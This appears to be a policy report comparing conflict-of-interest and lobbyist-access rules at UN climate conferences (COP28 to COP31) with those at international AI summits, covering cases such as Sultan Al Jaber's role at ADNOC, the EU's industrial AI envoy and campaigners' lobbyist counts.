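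Before the conference, the case for the split was reasonable. An article in Dialogue Earth argued that it would reduce the cost and the domestic political risk and make room for the Pacific states. COP31 Presidency (2026), a letter to the Parties after the June session in Bonn, presented that session as proof that the partnership worked, though a Presidency has an interest in saying so.

The conference ran two days over and failed to adopt its main political text. Veteran observers complained that the joint leadership lacked a single authority and left competing drafts unresolved until the final hours, according to *History*, by the campaign group Power Shift Africa. Sources disagree about who was chairing at the decisive moment. *History* says Murat Kurum of Turkey announced that there was no consensus, while Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2026), written within the hour, says a vice-president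 from Azerbaijan was in the chair.

This is fairly weak evidence against shared hosting. Power Shift Africa itself thought the leadership problem was "somewhat managed" and that the talks failed over substance. The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) recounts that delegations came to the closing session with two rival explanations: the text failed because it didn't name fossil fuels, or it failed because rich countries hadn't paid what they promised. Neither explanation involves the shared hosting. The Lowy Institute's *Antalya's no-deal outcome isn't the real story* (2026) argues that consensus may have been nearly impossible in such a hostile political climate, whoever was in charge.

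Some of the criticism concerns decisions that a single President could also have got wrong. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) reports that the Indian newspaper *The Hindu* faulted the leadership for pushing a cover text early instead of letting it emerge from the negotiations. With only one conference as evidence, we can't separate the effect of having two leaders from the effect of a bad year.

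The written agreement is still worth studying because its weak point was visible a year in advance: it didn't name who decides when the two countries disagree. By March 2026 The Global Observatory had already published questions about how they would resolve their differences and whether Turkey would have the final word. Two governments that share an AI summit could copy the public division of roles and add the missing clause. They would need it most for choices that affect companies in only one of the two countries.

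## Appointing the chair and separating other interests

The host government picks the COP President, and no conflict of interest policy limits its choice. How much this matters depends on the President's powers.

### What a COP President controls

COP Presidents influence almost every step leading to a final text. They set the order of work, so some disputes reach ministers early and others wait until the last night. They choose facilitators, often one minister from a richer country and one from a poorer country, to develop options on deadlocked issues. If that fails, the Presidency writes the compromise text, and delegations then struggle to restore any option it leaves out. Finally, the President decides whether countries have reached consensus and, if so, declares the text adopted.

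A President-designate spends most of the year before the conference meeting ministers and heads of government. Any company that sells to governments would value that access. If the President also has a job at a company, the company's interests may sway how the President runs the talks, or the President may use the access to help the company.

Under draft rule 22, a President may not represent a Party while presiding, so the host country has to send somebody else to speak for it. The rule keeps the President from arguing a government's case but not a company's, even if that government owns the company.

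### Sultan Al Jaber and ADNOC

Sultan Al Jaber stayed on as chief executive of ADNOC throughout his presidency of COP28. He was also the UAE's climate envoy and chaired Masdar, the country's state-backed renewable energy company, which his supporters saw as a qualification for the job.

The first evidence that the two organisations were not properly separate came in June 2023. The Guardian reported that ADNOC could read emails to and from the COP28 office, and that the office had consulted the company about how to answer a press enquiry. The office had described its email system as separate, but moved to a different server after the newspaper asked about the system.

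A more serious allegation followed in the week the conference opened. The BBC's *UAE planned to use COP28 climate talks to make oil deals* drew on leaked briefing documents from the Centre for Climate Reporting, a group of investigative journalists. Dewan and Rahimi's *Climate summit host UAE planned to use the event* describes the documents as country profiles, with talking points for Al Jaber to raise with foreign officials and details of each country's climate progress. BusinessLIVE's *Documents show UAE aimed to pursue oil and gas deals* (2023) reports that they covered meetings with at least 27 governments and included points that would further ADNOC's interests. The BBC counted 15 countries with which the UAE planned to discuss fossil fuel deals.

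Some of the points were quite specific. Hürriyet Daily News' *UAE sought to use COP28 'to advance oil deals'* quotes one, for a meeting with China, that ADNOC was "willing to jointly evaluate" liquefied natural gas opportunities in Mozambique, Canada and Australia. The COP28 team wrote the notes for meetings between July and October, when Al Jaber was supposed to be building support for a climate agreement.

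In its first reply, the team did not deny using the meetings for business and said that "private meetings are private". It declined to comment on what the participants had discussed, Rowlatt (2023) reported, and said that its work had focused on climate action. Two days later, Al Jaber called the allegations "false, not true, incorrect and not accurate" and an attempt to undermine his Presidency, according to a news report on a York University website. He also told reporters that he had never seen or used the talking points, and asked why the UAE would need a COP to do business.

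The documents are good evidence of what his staff prepared, but establishing what he said in the meetings would take the other governments' notes. Even if his denial is accurate and he never read the documents, people working for the Presidency were writing sales points for the President's company, which fails the test of separate roles.

### The remarks on a fossil fuel phase-out

The other controversy was about the science. On 21 November 2023, Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, challenged Al Jaber at an online event to take the lead on phasing out fossil fuels. DW quotes him as answering that there was "no science out there, or no scenario out there" in which a phase-out was what would limit warming to 1.5°C. Ateneo de Manila University (2023) reported that he also suggested a phase-out would take the world "back into caves". The Guardian published the video on 3 December,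 during the conference.

Axios' *COP28 president says there's "no science" in fossil fuel phase-out calls* (2023) contrasted his words with those of the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. Two days before the video appeared, Guterres had said that keeping to 1.5°C required the world to stop burning fossil fuels, not just reduce their use. Two international research bodies, the World Climate Research Programme and Future Earth, responded to the COP28 president's remarks by organising a statement by scientists that called for net zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050.

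At a press conference on 4 December, Al Jaber said, "We very much believe and respect the science," according to Dawn. He accepted that emissions had to fall by 43% by 2030, and described a phase-down and phase-out of fossil fuels as inevitable. S&P Global (2023) reported his main defence of his record, which was that no previous Presidency had actively asked governments to propose language on fossil fuels for the negotiated text.

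Al Jaber's original claim that there was no science behind a phase-out was wrong for coal at least, but it was easier to defend than the headlines suggested. S&P Global gives the scientific position of Jim Skea, who chaired the UN's climate science panel, as a large cut in fossil fuel use and a complete end to coal burned without carbon capture. It also cites a 60% fall in oil use by 2050, which would leave a good deal of oil in use. This is a less absolute position than the one Guterres had taken.

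Delegates might have taken the remark as a clumsy argument about definitions if the chair had had no stake in oil. Because he headed an oil company, they couldn't tell whether it reflected his reading of the evidence or his employer's interest. He then had to spend part of the conference's first week defending himself.

Al Jaber's supporters argued that an oil executive could win over other producers when an environment minister couldn't. The result gives this some support, since COP28 was the first COP to call for a transition away from fossil fuels. But to show that his position at ADNOC helped, someone would need to identify a producer that changed its stance because of it. An independent chair might have secured the same text or a stronger one.

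### COP29's two officials

Azerbaijan chose Mukhtar Babayev, its ecology minister, as President of COP29. He had worked for the state oil company SOCAR for more than two decades, at one point as its vice-president for ecology, but had left in 2018 to join the government. The case against him was therefore weaker than the case against Al Jaber. A long career can shape how someone sees an industry and leaves them with friends there, but Babayev did not answer to an oil company's board while he chaired the talks.

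The stronger evidence concerned Elnur Soltanov, the chief executive of COP29, who was also Azerbaijan's deputy energy minister and a SOCAR board member. The campaign group Global Witness had someone pose as a Hong Kong investor who might sponsor the conference and wanted to meet SOCAR. In a recorded video call, Soltanov discussed gas fields awaiting development and possible joint ventures, and offered to put the supposed investor in touch with the company. The BBC reported this in November 2024, a few days before the conference opened. It received no response from the COP29 team or SOCAR.

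Unlike the COP28 documents, this recording shows an official discussing oil and gas business in his own words. But Global Witness invented the investor and steered the conversation, no deal followed, and Soltanov also talked about solving the climate crisis and moving away from hydrocarbons. As chief executive, he organised the event but didn't chair the negotiations. The recording is decent evidence that he was willing to mix the two jobs, but it doesn't show whether SOCAR influenced the talks on climate finance, COP29's main business.

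### The chairs of COP30 and COP31

Brazil chose a career diplomat, André Corrêa do Lago, who had been its chief climate negotiator. He didn't work for Petrobras, the large oil company which the Brazilian state controls. Suba notes that Corrêa do Lago's team instead faced a backlash over partnerships with links to fossil fuel clients. Suba also credits recent Presidencies with some transparency measures, though not enough to amount to a proper system.

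Both leaders of COP31, Murat Kurum and Chris Bowen, were serving ministers. Bowen was responsible for energy as well as climate in Australia, which exports a lot of coal, and the opposition there complained that he would be a part-time minister. But every government delegate at a COP has a national economy to think about, and a duty to voters is different from a duty to a company.

| Conference | Official | Other position while in the role |
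|---|---|---|
| COP28 | Sultan Al Jaber, President | chief executive of ADNOC |
| COP29 | Mukhtar Babayev, President | ecology minister; formerly at SOCAR |
| COP29 | Elnur Soltanov, chief executive | deputy energy minister; SOCAR board member |
| COP30 | André Corrêa do Lago, President | diplomat |
| COP31 | Murat Kurum, President | environment minister |
| COP31 | Chris Bowen, President of Negotiations | climate and energy minister |

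Chairs without an oil job did not get stronger language on fossil fuels than chairs with one. In Suba's judgement, COP30 failed to confront fossil fuels, and COP31 couldn't adopt its main political text. The politics had become harder by then, and four conferences are too few to isolate the effect of the chair. Still, trust and the risk of misused access are better arguments for separating the roles than the claim that conflicted chairs produce weaker texts.

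### The rules that applied to them

When the BBC asked about the COP28 documents, the UN climate secretariat said it expected hosts to act without bias or self-interest. Such an expectation carries no penalty and makes nobody responsible for checking that hosts meet it.

*Who controls COP30* (2025), published by U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, explains that the UNFCCC has conflict-of-interest rules for members of its permanent committees, such as the Adaptation Committee and the body that supervises the Paris Agreement's carbon market. These members generally have to disclose conflicts and withdraw from decisions in which they have a personal or financial stake. No equivalent policy covers the COP as a whole. U4 adds that the committee rules tend to leave out how anyone verifies a disclosure, who monitors withdrawals, and what happens to a member who breaks the rules.

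An older example is the board of the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which approved carbon-cutting projects in developing countries under the Kyoto Protocol. It adopted a code of conduct in 2009 and revised it in 2012. A UNFCCC background paper lists the members' duties, including having no personal or direct financial interest in a matter under consideration. A board member deciding whether a single project could earn carbon credits therefore faced a stricter written rule than the President of a COP. But the rule was fairly soft, because the CDM Executive Board's *Code of Conduct* let members use "personal discretion" to decide whether they had a conflict.

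People at UNFCCC events must also follow the *Code of Conduct*, which prohibits harassment and requires them to treat others respectfully and cooperate with security staff. Rules like these about personal behavior wouldn't have stopped an official from discussing a gas deal.

### What a working safeguard would contain

U4 wants a single policy for the whole convention, with published declarations, rules on withdrawing from decisions, and an independent ethics office to review disclosures and investigate breaches. It cites the World Health Organization's rules on dealing with outside bodies as a model. *Clearing the Air*, an article in the *Journal of Environmental Law*, also looks to other international forums for good practice. Some of these measures would work much better than others for a COP President.

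Recusal, or withdrawing from decisions, suits a committee that considers one project at a time. A member with shares in a wind farm can leave the room while the others discuss it. A COP President who runs an oil company would have to withdraw from the talks on emissions, finance and the cover decision, which are most of the President's work. The only real remedy is to leave the company post before becoming President-designate, and to sell any shares or hand them to an independent trustee. A leave of absence is weaker because the person expects to return to the company.

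Publishing a declaration of interests takes little effort and would have helped with Babayev and Soltanov. It should list past and current employers, and cover the chief executive and senior advisers. U4 also suggests a "cooling-off" period for people who move straight from industry lobbying into UNFCCC posts. This would not have excluded Babayev, who had been out of SOCAR for about six years.

Separate staff and computer systems address the failures at COP28 most directly. The Presidency's staff shouldn't write talking points for a company, and the company shouldn't be able to read the Presidency's email. An outside auditor could check the computer systems. Published summaries of meetings with outside interests, which Suba asked the COP31 leadership for, would make it riskier to misuse access, although officials could still talk privately after a meeting.

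Enforcement is the hardest part. The COP formally elects its President at the start of the session, by which time the President-designate has already done most of a year's diplomacy. The COP28 talking points dated from that period, so a rule that applied only to the elected President would have come too late. The host country agreement could bind the designate sooner, but the secretariat would then have to discipline a government it depends on for the venue. An ethics office inside the secretariat would have the same problem. Its most useful power might be to publish what it finds without asking the host's permission.

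### Who ran the AI summits

An AI summit's chair has fewer formal powers than a COP President, but fewer people are in a position to object to the chair's decisions. The host's team decides on the programme and drafts the statement, so the team's interests matter at least as much as the chair's.

To prepare the Bletchley summit, Britain appointed Jonathan Black, a senior official, and Matt Clifford, a co-founder of Entrepreneur First, which invests in technology start-ups, some of them in AI. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce at the time, had a more direct tie because he had invested in Anthropic, a frontier AI company. The government said Hogarth had agreed to measures to manage his conflicts, including selling personal holdings in companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that the taskforce was to examine. This is closer to a proper safeguard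 than anything the UAE or Azerbaijan offered, because it dealt with the stake itself and the public knew about it before the summit.

Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the Paris summit, used to head the GSMA, the trade association for mobile phone operators. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* criticises her for dismissing existential risks from AI as "science fiction", and complains of a revolving door between the French government and industry. It gives the example of Cédric O, a former digital minister who co-founded the French AI company Mistral, and accuses the summit of promoting Mistral relentlessly. The article is an opinion piece and includes no reply from Bouverot, O or Mistral.

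Neither charge shows that the summit's organisers had a conflict of interest. Transformer doesn't claim that O helped to run the summit, or that Bouverot had a stake in an AI company. Like Al Jaber, Bouverot was responsible for a summit and made a remark playing down a danger that many participants had come to discuss. But people can think a risk is exaggerated without profiting from that view, and a conflict-of-interest rule wouldn't stop a government from appointing them.

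In India, career civil servants did most of the organising, through the electronics and IT ministry and its IndiaAI Mission. The mission also subsidises computing power for Indian AI developers, so its officials had an institutional reason to showcase those companies, though that is different from having a private stake in them.

The summit series did not require any of these people to declare anything, so any duty to do so came from national law or the terms of their appointment. Indian civil servants, for example, need permission to take outside work and must report their property to the government. In France, ministers and the president's advisers file declarations of interests with a transparency authority, but it is unclear whether that duty extended to a summit envoy. There is little public information about any of the three teams, but without published declarations that would be true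 even if serious conflicts existed.

### The EU's envoy for industrial AI

A dispute in Brussels shows what happens when written rules do exist. In early June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens, as its first special envoy for industrial AI. He advises on policy rather than chairing a summit, but his role raises the same question about outside interests. According to the Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, he is an unpaid special adviser until 31 March 2027, reports on industrial AI with "a particular focus on AI infrastructure", and also advises on EU legislation.

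The Commission said it had assessed the adviser's outside activities thoroughly beforehand and found no conflict. He agreed to suspend his positions at Google Cloud and C3.ai, a business software company, during his term. When reporters asked for more detail, a spokesperson gave none, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026). *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that 41 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to publish his declaration of interests and its own conflict assessment. The Commission said his Siemens role posed no conflict. Its digital spokesperson said it stood fully behind the AI Act and that the adviser's role concerned innovation.

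On 10 June, four civil society groups asked for the appointment to be revoked. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), invokes two rules. The Commission's rules on special advisers require the responsible Commissioner to ensure that an adviser's duties don't conflict with any outside activity. Article 11 of the EU Staff Regulations bars officials from dealing with matters in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence, and it applies to special advisers too. The groups named four interests:

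- Siemens, which had recently lobbied to take AI in sectors with their own product rules out of the AI Act, and spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying the EU.
- C3.ai, in which Snabe still held shares worth over $4 million.
- Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power generation for data centres. He sat on its board and owned its securities.
- Temasek, a Singaporean investment fund with holdings in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba. He sat on this board as well.

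The C3.ai shares are the clearest problem, because suspending an advisory role leaves a shareholding in place. The groups learned of the EU adviser's shares from filings with the American securities regulator, which US disclosure law requires.

The Commission said it appointed Snabe for expertise it couldn't readily find among its own staff. Al Jaber's supporters made a similar argument, but it is more persuasive for an adviser, who gives one opinion among several, than for a chair, who has to be fair to everyone. It would be more persuasive still if readers of the advice could see the adviser's full declaration.

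Three months later the groups still had no answer. On 10 September the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). At that stage the Ombudsman was asking the Commission to put right its failure to reply, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). The European Ombudsman's case page of 12 November, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), addresses the substance of the complaint, which is whether the Commission followed both sets of rules. It lists the complaint under failure to deal properly with conflicts of interest and failure to be proactively transparent. Those headings classify the complainants' allegations and are not findings against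 the Commission or Snabe.

Snabe kept working in the meantime, and at the end of November he published a blueprint that proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 and concentrating on sectors including manufacturing (EUbusiness, November 2026, "Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy"). More data centres would plausibly help Bloom Energy, and more AI in factories would help Siemens. An envoy with no investments might well have recommended the same things, since the Commission had asked for advice on infrastructure and industry. Readers can't easily tell whether Snabe's interests influenced the blueprint, and delegates had the same difficulty with Al Jaber's views on oil.

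The Commission has had warnings before. In 2015 the Ombudsman found that it had failed to address conflict of interest concerns about another special adviser, the German politician Edmund Stoiber. A wider inquiry into special advisers ran from May 2016 to June 2017 (European Ombudsman, 2016). The Ombudsman found no maladministration but made ten suggestions, including that the Commission assess conflicts more proactively. Yet in 2020, the Ombudsman later recounted, the Commission did not carry out the mandatory check on an adviser with a new job at an energy company until a month after her official appointment.

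The EU rules gave the four groups a standard to cite and an independent office to complain to, neither of which exists for a COP President or an AI summit envoy. But the Ombudsman can only make recommendations, and if this inquiry lasts as long as the one of 2016–17, it will end several months after Snabe's term does. Summit envoys also serve short terms, so a check on their interests has to come before the appointment to be of much use.

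## Deciding which company representatives get in

A conflict-of-interest rule for the Presidency covers a handful of officials. Tens of thousands of other people attend a COP, and campaigners counted 1,602 fossil fuel lobbyists at COP30. AI summits tend to invite far fewer companies, but seat some of their executives beside presidents and prime ministers. Organisers therefore have to decide both how many people companies can send and how much access those people get to decision-makers.

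### The badges

A company can't register for a COP in its own name. Somebody with the right to nominate participants has to put its staff forward, and their badge depends on who that is:

- A government can put people on its official delegation with a Party badge, which admits them to the negotiations.
- It can also give a Party overflow badge to a guest who isn't on its negotiating team.
- An accredited observer organisation can nominate people. Trade associations count as non-governmental organisations (NGOs), so oil companies often send staff through them.
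- The host country can invite guests of its own.

Observers compete for a limited number of places. The UNFCCC secretariat's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026) reports that the COP had admitted 4,081 observer organisations by the end of 2025, and that about 1,250 more applications were pending in March 2026. Some governments, however, issue overflow badges without limit, a practice Transparency International criticises in *Lack of transparency over lobbying at UN climate talks undermines public trust*. At COP30, governments registered more overflow guests (8,979) than official delegates (7,527).

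Overflow badges may also get people closer to the talks. Pascoe Sabido, a campaigner at the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, says they admit oil executives to private negotiating spaces and government-only areas (Sabido (2026), in *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure*).

How a company usually gets its representatives into a climate conference depends on the kind of company. In *Tracing inclusivity at UNFCCC conferences through side events and interest group dynamics*, Xie, Escher and colleagues identified who had nominated 2,347 delegates with fossil fuel ties at COP28. State-owned companies from developing countries mostly came on government badges, while international oil companies relied more on business associations based in rich countries. The host, the UAE, nominated 7.6% of these delegates, more than anyone else.

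### How campaigners count fossil fuel lobbyists

Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of more than 450 organisations that wants the industry out of the talks, has analysed the participant lists since 2021.

| Conference | Fossil fuel lobbyists counted | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| COP26, Glasgow | 503 | – |
| COP27, Sharm el-Sheikh | 636 | – |
| COP28, Dubai | 2,456 | 2.5–3% |
| COP29, Baku | 1,773 | 3.4% |
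| COP30, Belém | 1,602 | 3.8% |

The analysts start from the provisional list of participants, which the secretariat publishes as each COP opens. It gives each person's delegation and any employer they disclosed. They look up those organisations on company websites, in lobbying registers and news reports, and in their own lists from earlier years. *KBPO's fossil fuel lobbyist research* (Kick Big Polluters Out, 2025) defines a lobbyist as a delegate whose organisation or delegation "can be reasonably assumed" to want to influence policy in the industry's interest. This is a judgement about the organisation, and the coalition says it cannot track what any individual does at the conference.

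The method misses anyone who conceals a tie to the industry. It also leaves out consultants and lawyers whose firms have clients in many sectors, even if they spend the conference working for an oil company. The coalition therefore calls its totals conservative.

But the method can also over-count. AFP's *Fossil fuel lobbyists out in force at Amazon climate talks* (2025) found unexpected names on the COP30 list, including the Danish wind power company Ørsted, which still trades gas, and the French utility EDF, which gets most of its power from nuclear plants. The Venice Sustainability Foundation was listed because the Italian oil company Eni is a member. Patrick Galey of Global Witness, one of the analysts, defended including the renewable subsidiaries of fossil fuel firms, saying they are "at the beck and call" of their parents. Patrick Pouyanné, the chief executive of TotalEnergies, rejected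 the lobbyist label even for himself and said he had come because he believed in dialogue.

Trade associations probably distort the total more than these individual companies do, because if an association is counted, so is everyone on its delegation. The coalition's COP30 press release, allAfrica's *Fossil Fuel Lobbyists Flood COP30 Climate Talks in Brazil* (2025), lists 148 people from the International Chamber of Commerce. Yet Xie and colleagues report that staff of major oil and gas companies made up less than 10% of the Chamber's delegation at COP28. The release also lists 60 people from Abeeólica, Brazil's wind power association. Together the ten largest associations brought 483 people, or 30% of the COP30 total. In these counts, "fossil fuel lobbyist" roughly means "someone who came with an organisation tied to fossil fuels", and many of those people may have had other business there.

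The procedure has also changed from year to year. For COP29, a language model made a first assessment of each organisation and investigators then checked the results by hand, according to Global Witness' *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations at COP29*. It is unclear which banks count. The coalition's method document excludes banks with clients across many sectors, but its COP30 press release says the coalition included institutions that had provided significant financing to fossil fuel companies.

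### Reading the trend

The count of fossil fuel lobbyists nearly quadrupled between COP27 and COP28, partly because the conference grew. The secretariat's combined figure for official delegates, overflow guests and observers rose 75%, from 35,254 to 61,841. If the lobbyists' share had stayed the same, their count would have reached only about 1,100. COP28 was also the first conference where participants had to say whom they represented, and Global Witness' *Record number of fossil fuel lobbyists granted access to COP28 climate talks* acknowledges that this revealed people who would previously have gone unnoticed. Nobody knows how much of the remaining increase came from more lobbyists attending rather than from the new disclosure rule.

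The number of lobbyists fell by about 10% from COP29 to COP30, from 1,773 to 1,602. Total attendance fell faster, from 52,305 to roughly 42,000, so the lobbyists' share rose from 3.4% to 3.8%. The coalition's headline was about the largest share ever, but the same data could have supported a headline about 171 fewer lobbyists. Neither the number nor the share alone shows whether access became easier.

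The series then breaks off, because Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) counts organisations instead of people. It finds 103 with poor scores from InfluenceMap, a think tank that rates how companies lobby on climate policy. Sixty are fossil fuel groups, and the others include banks, food companies and Amazon. (The sector breakdown adds up to 105, so there may be some double counting.) Lobbying scores are arguably a better test of who deserves scrutiny, because they reflect what an organisation has lobbied for and not only what it sells. But 103 organisations can't be compared with 1,602 people, so the figures don't show whether the fossil fuel presence grew or shrank in Antalya.

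The COP31 figures are more useful for working out whom an admission rule would reach:

| Badge at COP31 | Flagged delegates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Party overflow | 222 | 44% |
| NGO | 203 | 41% |
| Guest of the host country | 45 | 9% |
| Official delegation | 31 | 6% |

A rule that applies only to NGOs would cover 203 of these 501 people, because governments invited the other 298. At COP29 it would have covered a smaller share. Transparency International found that nearly 70% of the lobbyists in the count held Party or overflow badges, and that 339 of them were registered as negotiators. Companies could also get around the rule by asking a friendly government for overflow badges.

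### What participants have to disclose

Until 2023 a delegate could attend a UN climate conference without naming an employer. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *UN Climate treaty participants required to disclose industry ties* (2023), Sabido says that TotalEnergies' head lobbyists got into COP27 anonymously because the company had paid an NGO to bring them.

Since COP28 the secretariat has asked all participants for their organisation, their job title and their relationship to whoever nominated them. If they decline to describe that relationship, the public list says they "declined to disclose", as The Journal reported. These details did not reveal who was paying for a delegate's trip, so someone from a think tank could name the think tank and leave out the oil company that funded the visit.

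At COP30, the secretariat began asking observers and people on "global climate action" badges to name their immediate source of funding and declare that their participation is aligned with the goals of the climate treaties, according to UNFCCC's *Changes to the registration system and process*. Both answers are optional, but the participant list shows when someone refuses. The questions don't apply to official delegates or overflow guests.

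Governments' guests therefore face the lighter rules, and they also disclose less under the rules that cover them. Transparency International found 6,209 people at COP29 who hadn't disclosed an affiliation, over 90% of them on national badges. Its *Transparency concerns at COP30* found that 54% of national delegates gave no type of affiliation or chose a vague one such as "guest". For COP31, the news agency IANS reported a preliminary analysis by the group in which 19% of national delegates declined to state their relationship to whoever nominated them. Including the "guest" category raised that figure to 42%. The COP30 and COP31 percentages may be based on different questions, so the apparent improvement could be illusory. A missing answer isn't evidence of an industry tie, since some delegates may have skipped the question.

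Governments have started to discuss the problem. On 13 June 2026, during the mid-year session in Bonn, the UNFCCC held its first open dialogue on integrity and transparency, which included conflicts of interest. Demand Climate Justice's *SB64 Intervention* (2026), a statement for two networks of campaign groups, reports that most of those present, including Parties, saw a need to act. The networks want the disclosure rules for observers to become mandatory and to cover people with Party and overflow badges too.

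The formal result was much more modest. The draft conclusions of 18 June, *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026), ask governments to verify their delegates' registrations, including those of overflow guests, and to nominate only "legally qualified" representatives, but do not mention conflicts of interest.

### The tobacco treaty

Campaigners often cite global health bodies as the alternative. *How UN climate negotiations can end fossil fuel-industry influence* (Martini and Miller, 2025) argues that most of these bodies have safeguards against industry interference that the COPs lack. The best-known safeguard is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty, which requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests.

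Guidelines from 2008 for the tobacco control treaty start from the premise that the interests of the tobacco industry and of public health conflict irreconcilably. They advise governments to deal with the industry only when strictly necessary to regulate it, and to be open about those contacts. They also advise governments not to include anyone who works for the industry in their delegations to the treaty's conferences. The guidelines therefore cover the badges that governments hand out, unlike the UNFCCC's newest disclosure rules.

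Tobacco companies have kept trying to influence the treaty. In 2017 Reuters published internal Philip Morris documents that described a campaign to do so, and reported that company staff had met delegates away from the venue during the 2016 conference in India. Excluding lobbyists from the building makes their work harder and makes secret meetings more embarrassing for a government, but it doesn't stop them from meeting delegates elsewhere.

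The tobacco rule would be hard to copy at climate conferences. Public health gains if cigarette companies disappear, whereas governments need energy companies to cut methane leaks and build replacements for coal and gas plants. Some oil companies are also part of the state. Countries at the COP, including oil exporters, would have to agree by consensus on how to define the excluded industry. Ørsted and EDF, which are only awkward to classify in campaigners' counts, would become the subject of disputes about who can enter.

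The premise fits AI even less well, because most governments want AI companies to succeed and disagree only about the conditions. The advice to limit private contacts and disclose them doesn't depend on that premise and would suit an AI summit.

### Does attendance change the outcome?

The research gives much clearer evidence of access than of influence. Xie and colleagues analysed 20 years of side events, the talks and panels that run alongside the negotiations. Organisations that had nominated fossil fuel lobbyists made up 16% of the network of groups hosting energy events. They mostly talked about renewable energy, and they had few partners and were at the edge of the network. This suggests that the industry doesn't exert much influence through side events. But governments don't agree texts there, and the study doesn't trace lobbying through personal contacts or compare company positions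 with decisions.

Transparency International's *Fossil fuel interests are undermining UN climate negotiations* concludes that industry-linked delegates shape language and ambition inside the negotiating rooms. It summarises a report based on 39 interviews with negotiators, observers and researchers, and on observation at COP29 and in Bonn. Accounts from people who were in those rooms are useful, but interviews can't establish what a text would have said without the lobbyists, and someone who expects to find industry influence may attribute too much to it. Depledge's account of lobbyists coaching OPEC delegates before COP1 is more specific, but it covers one negotiation three decades ago.

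The annual totals don't help much either. COP28 had the most lobbyists on record and also produced the first call for a transition away from fossil fuels. That doesn't mean the lobbyists improved the text. Companies may have sent more people because fossil fuels were up for discussion.

A researcher could get better evidence by taking what a company asked for in writing, finding out which government gave the company's staff badges, and checking whether that government then proposed similar wording. The researcher would need disclosures from government guests and a record of who proposed what. Until someone does this, the main reasons for tighter admission are public trust, fairness, and the risk that privileged access gives companies influence that outsiders can't detect.

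### Whom EU governments brought to COP31

Governments can restrict their own guest lists without waiting for the COP to agree on a rule. The Fossil Free Politics coalition asked the European Commission and ministers in France, Italy and Belgium not to accredit fossil fuel lobbyists for COP31, even on overflow badges. Those three countries had brought more fossil fuel lobbyists than other EU members.

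The response was mixed. France brought 17 people whom the coalition classed as fossil fuel lobbyists, down from 22 at COP30, again including Pouyanné. Italy's total rose from 12 to 50. Belgium left out two gas companies but invited five people from Jan de Nul, an offshore contractor. The Commission, which had given the industry five places at COP28, brought no fossil fuel lobbyists for the third year running but wouldn't promise to continue.

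Sabido announced these results under a headline about the EU bringing fewer lobbyists, but the combined number from France and Italy rose from 34 to 67, and the article gives no total for the whole EU. According to the IANS report, EU member states still registered 780 business guests of all kinds, 98% of them with overflow badges.

Sabido (2026), in *EU governments at COP31*, counts 132 lobbyists brought by EU governments and the Commission at COP28, 116 at COP29 and 84 at COP30, and attributes the decline partly to campaigning. The total fell by 36% over that period, but the worldwide count fell by 35%, so EU governments may have only followed the general trend. The Commission's three years without any lobbyists are better evidence of a deliberate change, because smaller conferences alone are unlikely to cause a lasting drop to zero.

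Australia, which led the negotiations at COP31, didn't set a good example. Transparency International's preliminary analysis linked 43 of the 218 business participants in Australia's delegation to the fossil fuel sector. In *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations*, Anderson (2026) also cites a report that the asset manager BlackRock was on France's delegation. A ban covering only oil and gas companies would not exclude an asset manager.

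### Who gets into an AI summit

The AI summits have no accreditation system, so the host draws up the guest list. Britain's published list for Bletchley Park named organisations but not the people they sent. It included about 40 companies and industry bodies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and China's Tencent and Alibaba. It also listed a similar number of universities, research institutes and civil society groups. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals still complained in an open letter that the summit marginalised the workers and communities that AI would affect most.

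Not everyone admitted to the summit could attend every meeting. On the second day, a smaller group of governments met leading AI companies and backed a role for governments in testing new models before release. China, which had attended the first day and signed the summit declaration, was not among the governments that backed the plan.

Company executives have since met leaders in more prominent settings. In Seoul they joined heads of government in a leaders' session held by video, while China took part only in the ministers' meeting the next day. New Delhi held a separate roundtable for chief executives. In June 2026 AI executives sat at the table with the leaders of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, in Évian. (The G7 isn't part of the AI summit series, but many of the same governments and companies take part in both.)

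COPs admit hundreds of company representatives with little formal status, whereas AI summits give a few companies direct access to leaders. Pouyanné, for example, runs one of the world's largest oil companies but entered COP31 as a guest of France on an overflow badge. Ten executives in a leaders' session could easily have more influence than 500 people at side events, so a head count like the one Kick Big Polluters Out made for COP30 would make AI summits look less exposed to industry than they are.

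A more informative record of an AI summit would show which sessions each company attended, who represented it, who else was in the room, and whether governments had already settled the text. The Bletchley list was a reasonable start, but it includes none of this information.

### Can a summit do without the companies?

Frontier AI companies have a better claim to a place at safety summits than oil companies have at climate conferences, because they know things that governments can't easily find out elsewhere. They can examine models before release, and they have internal test results and records of what went wrong. Officials who want to promise that developers will test for a particular danger need to know whether such a test exists. Climate negotiators depend much less on oil companies for basic facts, since public research institutions measure emissions and temperatures.

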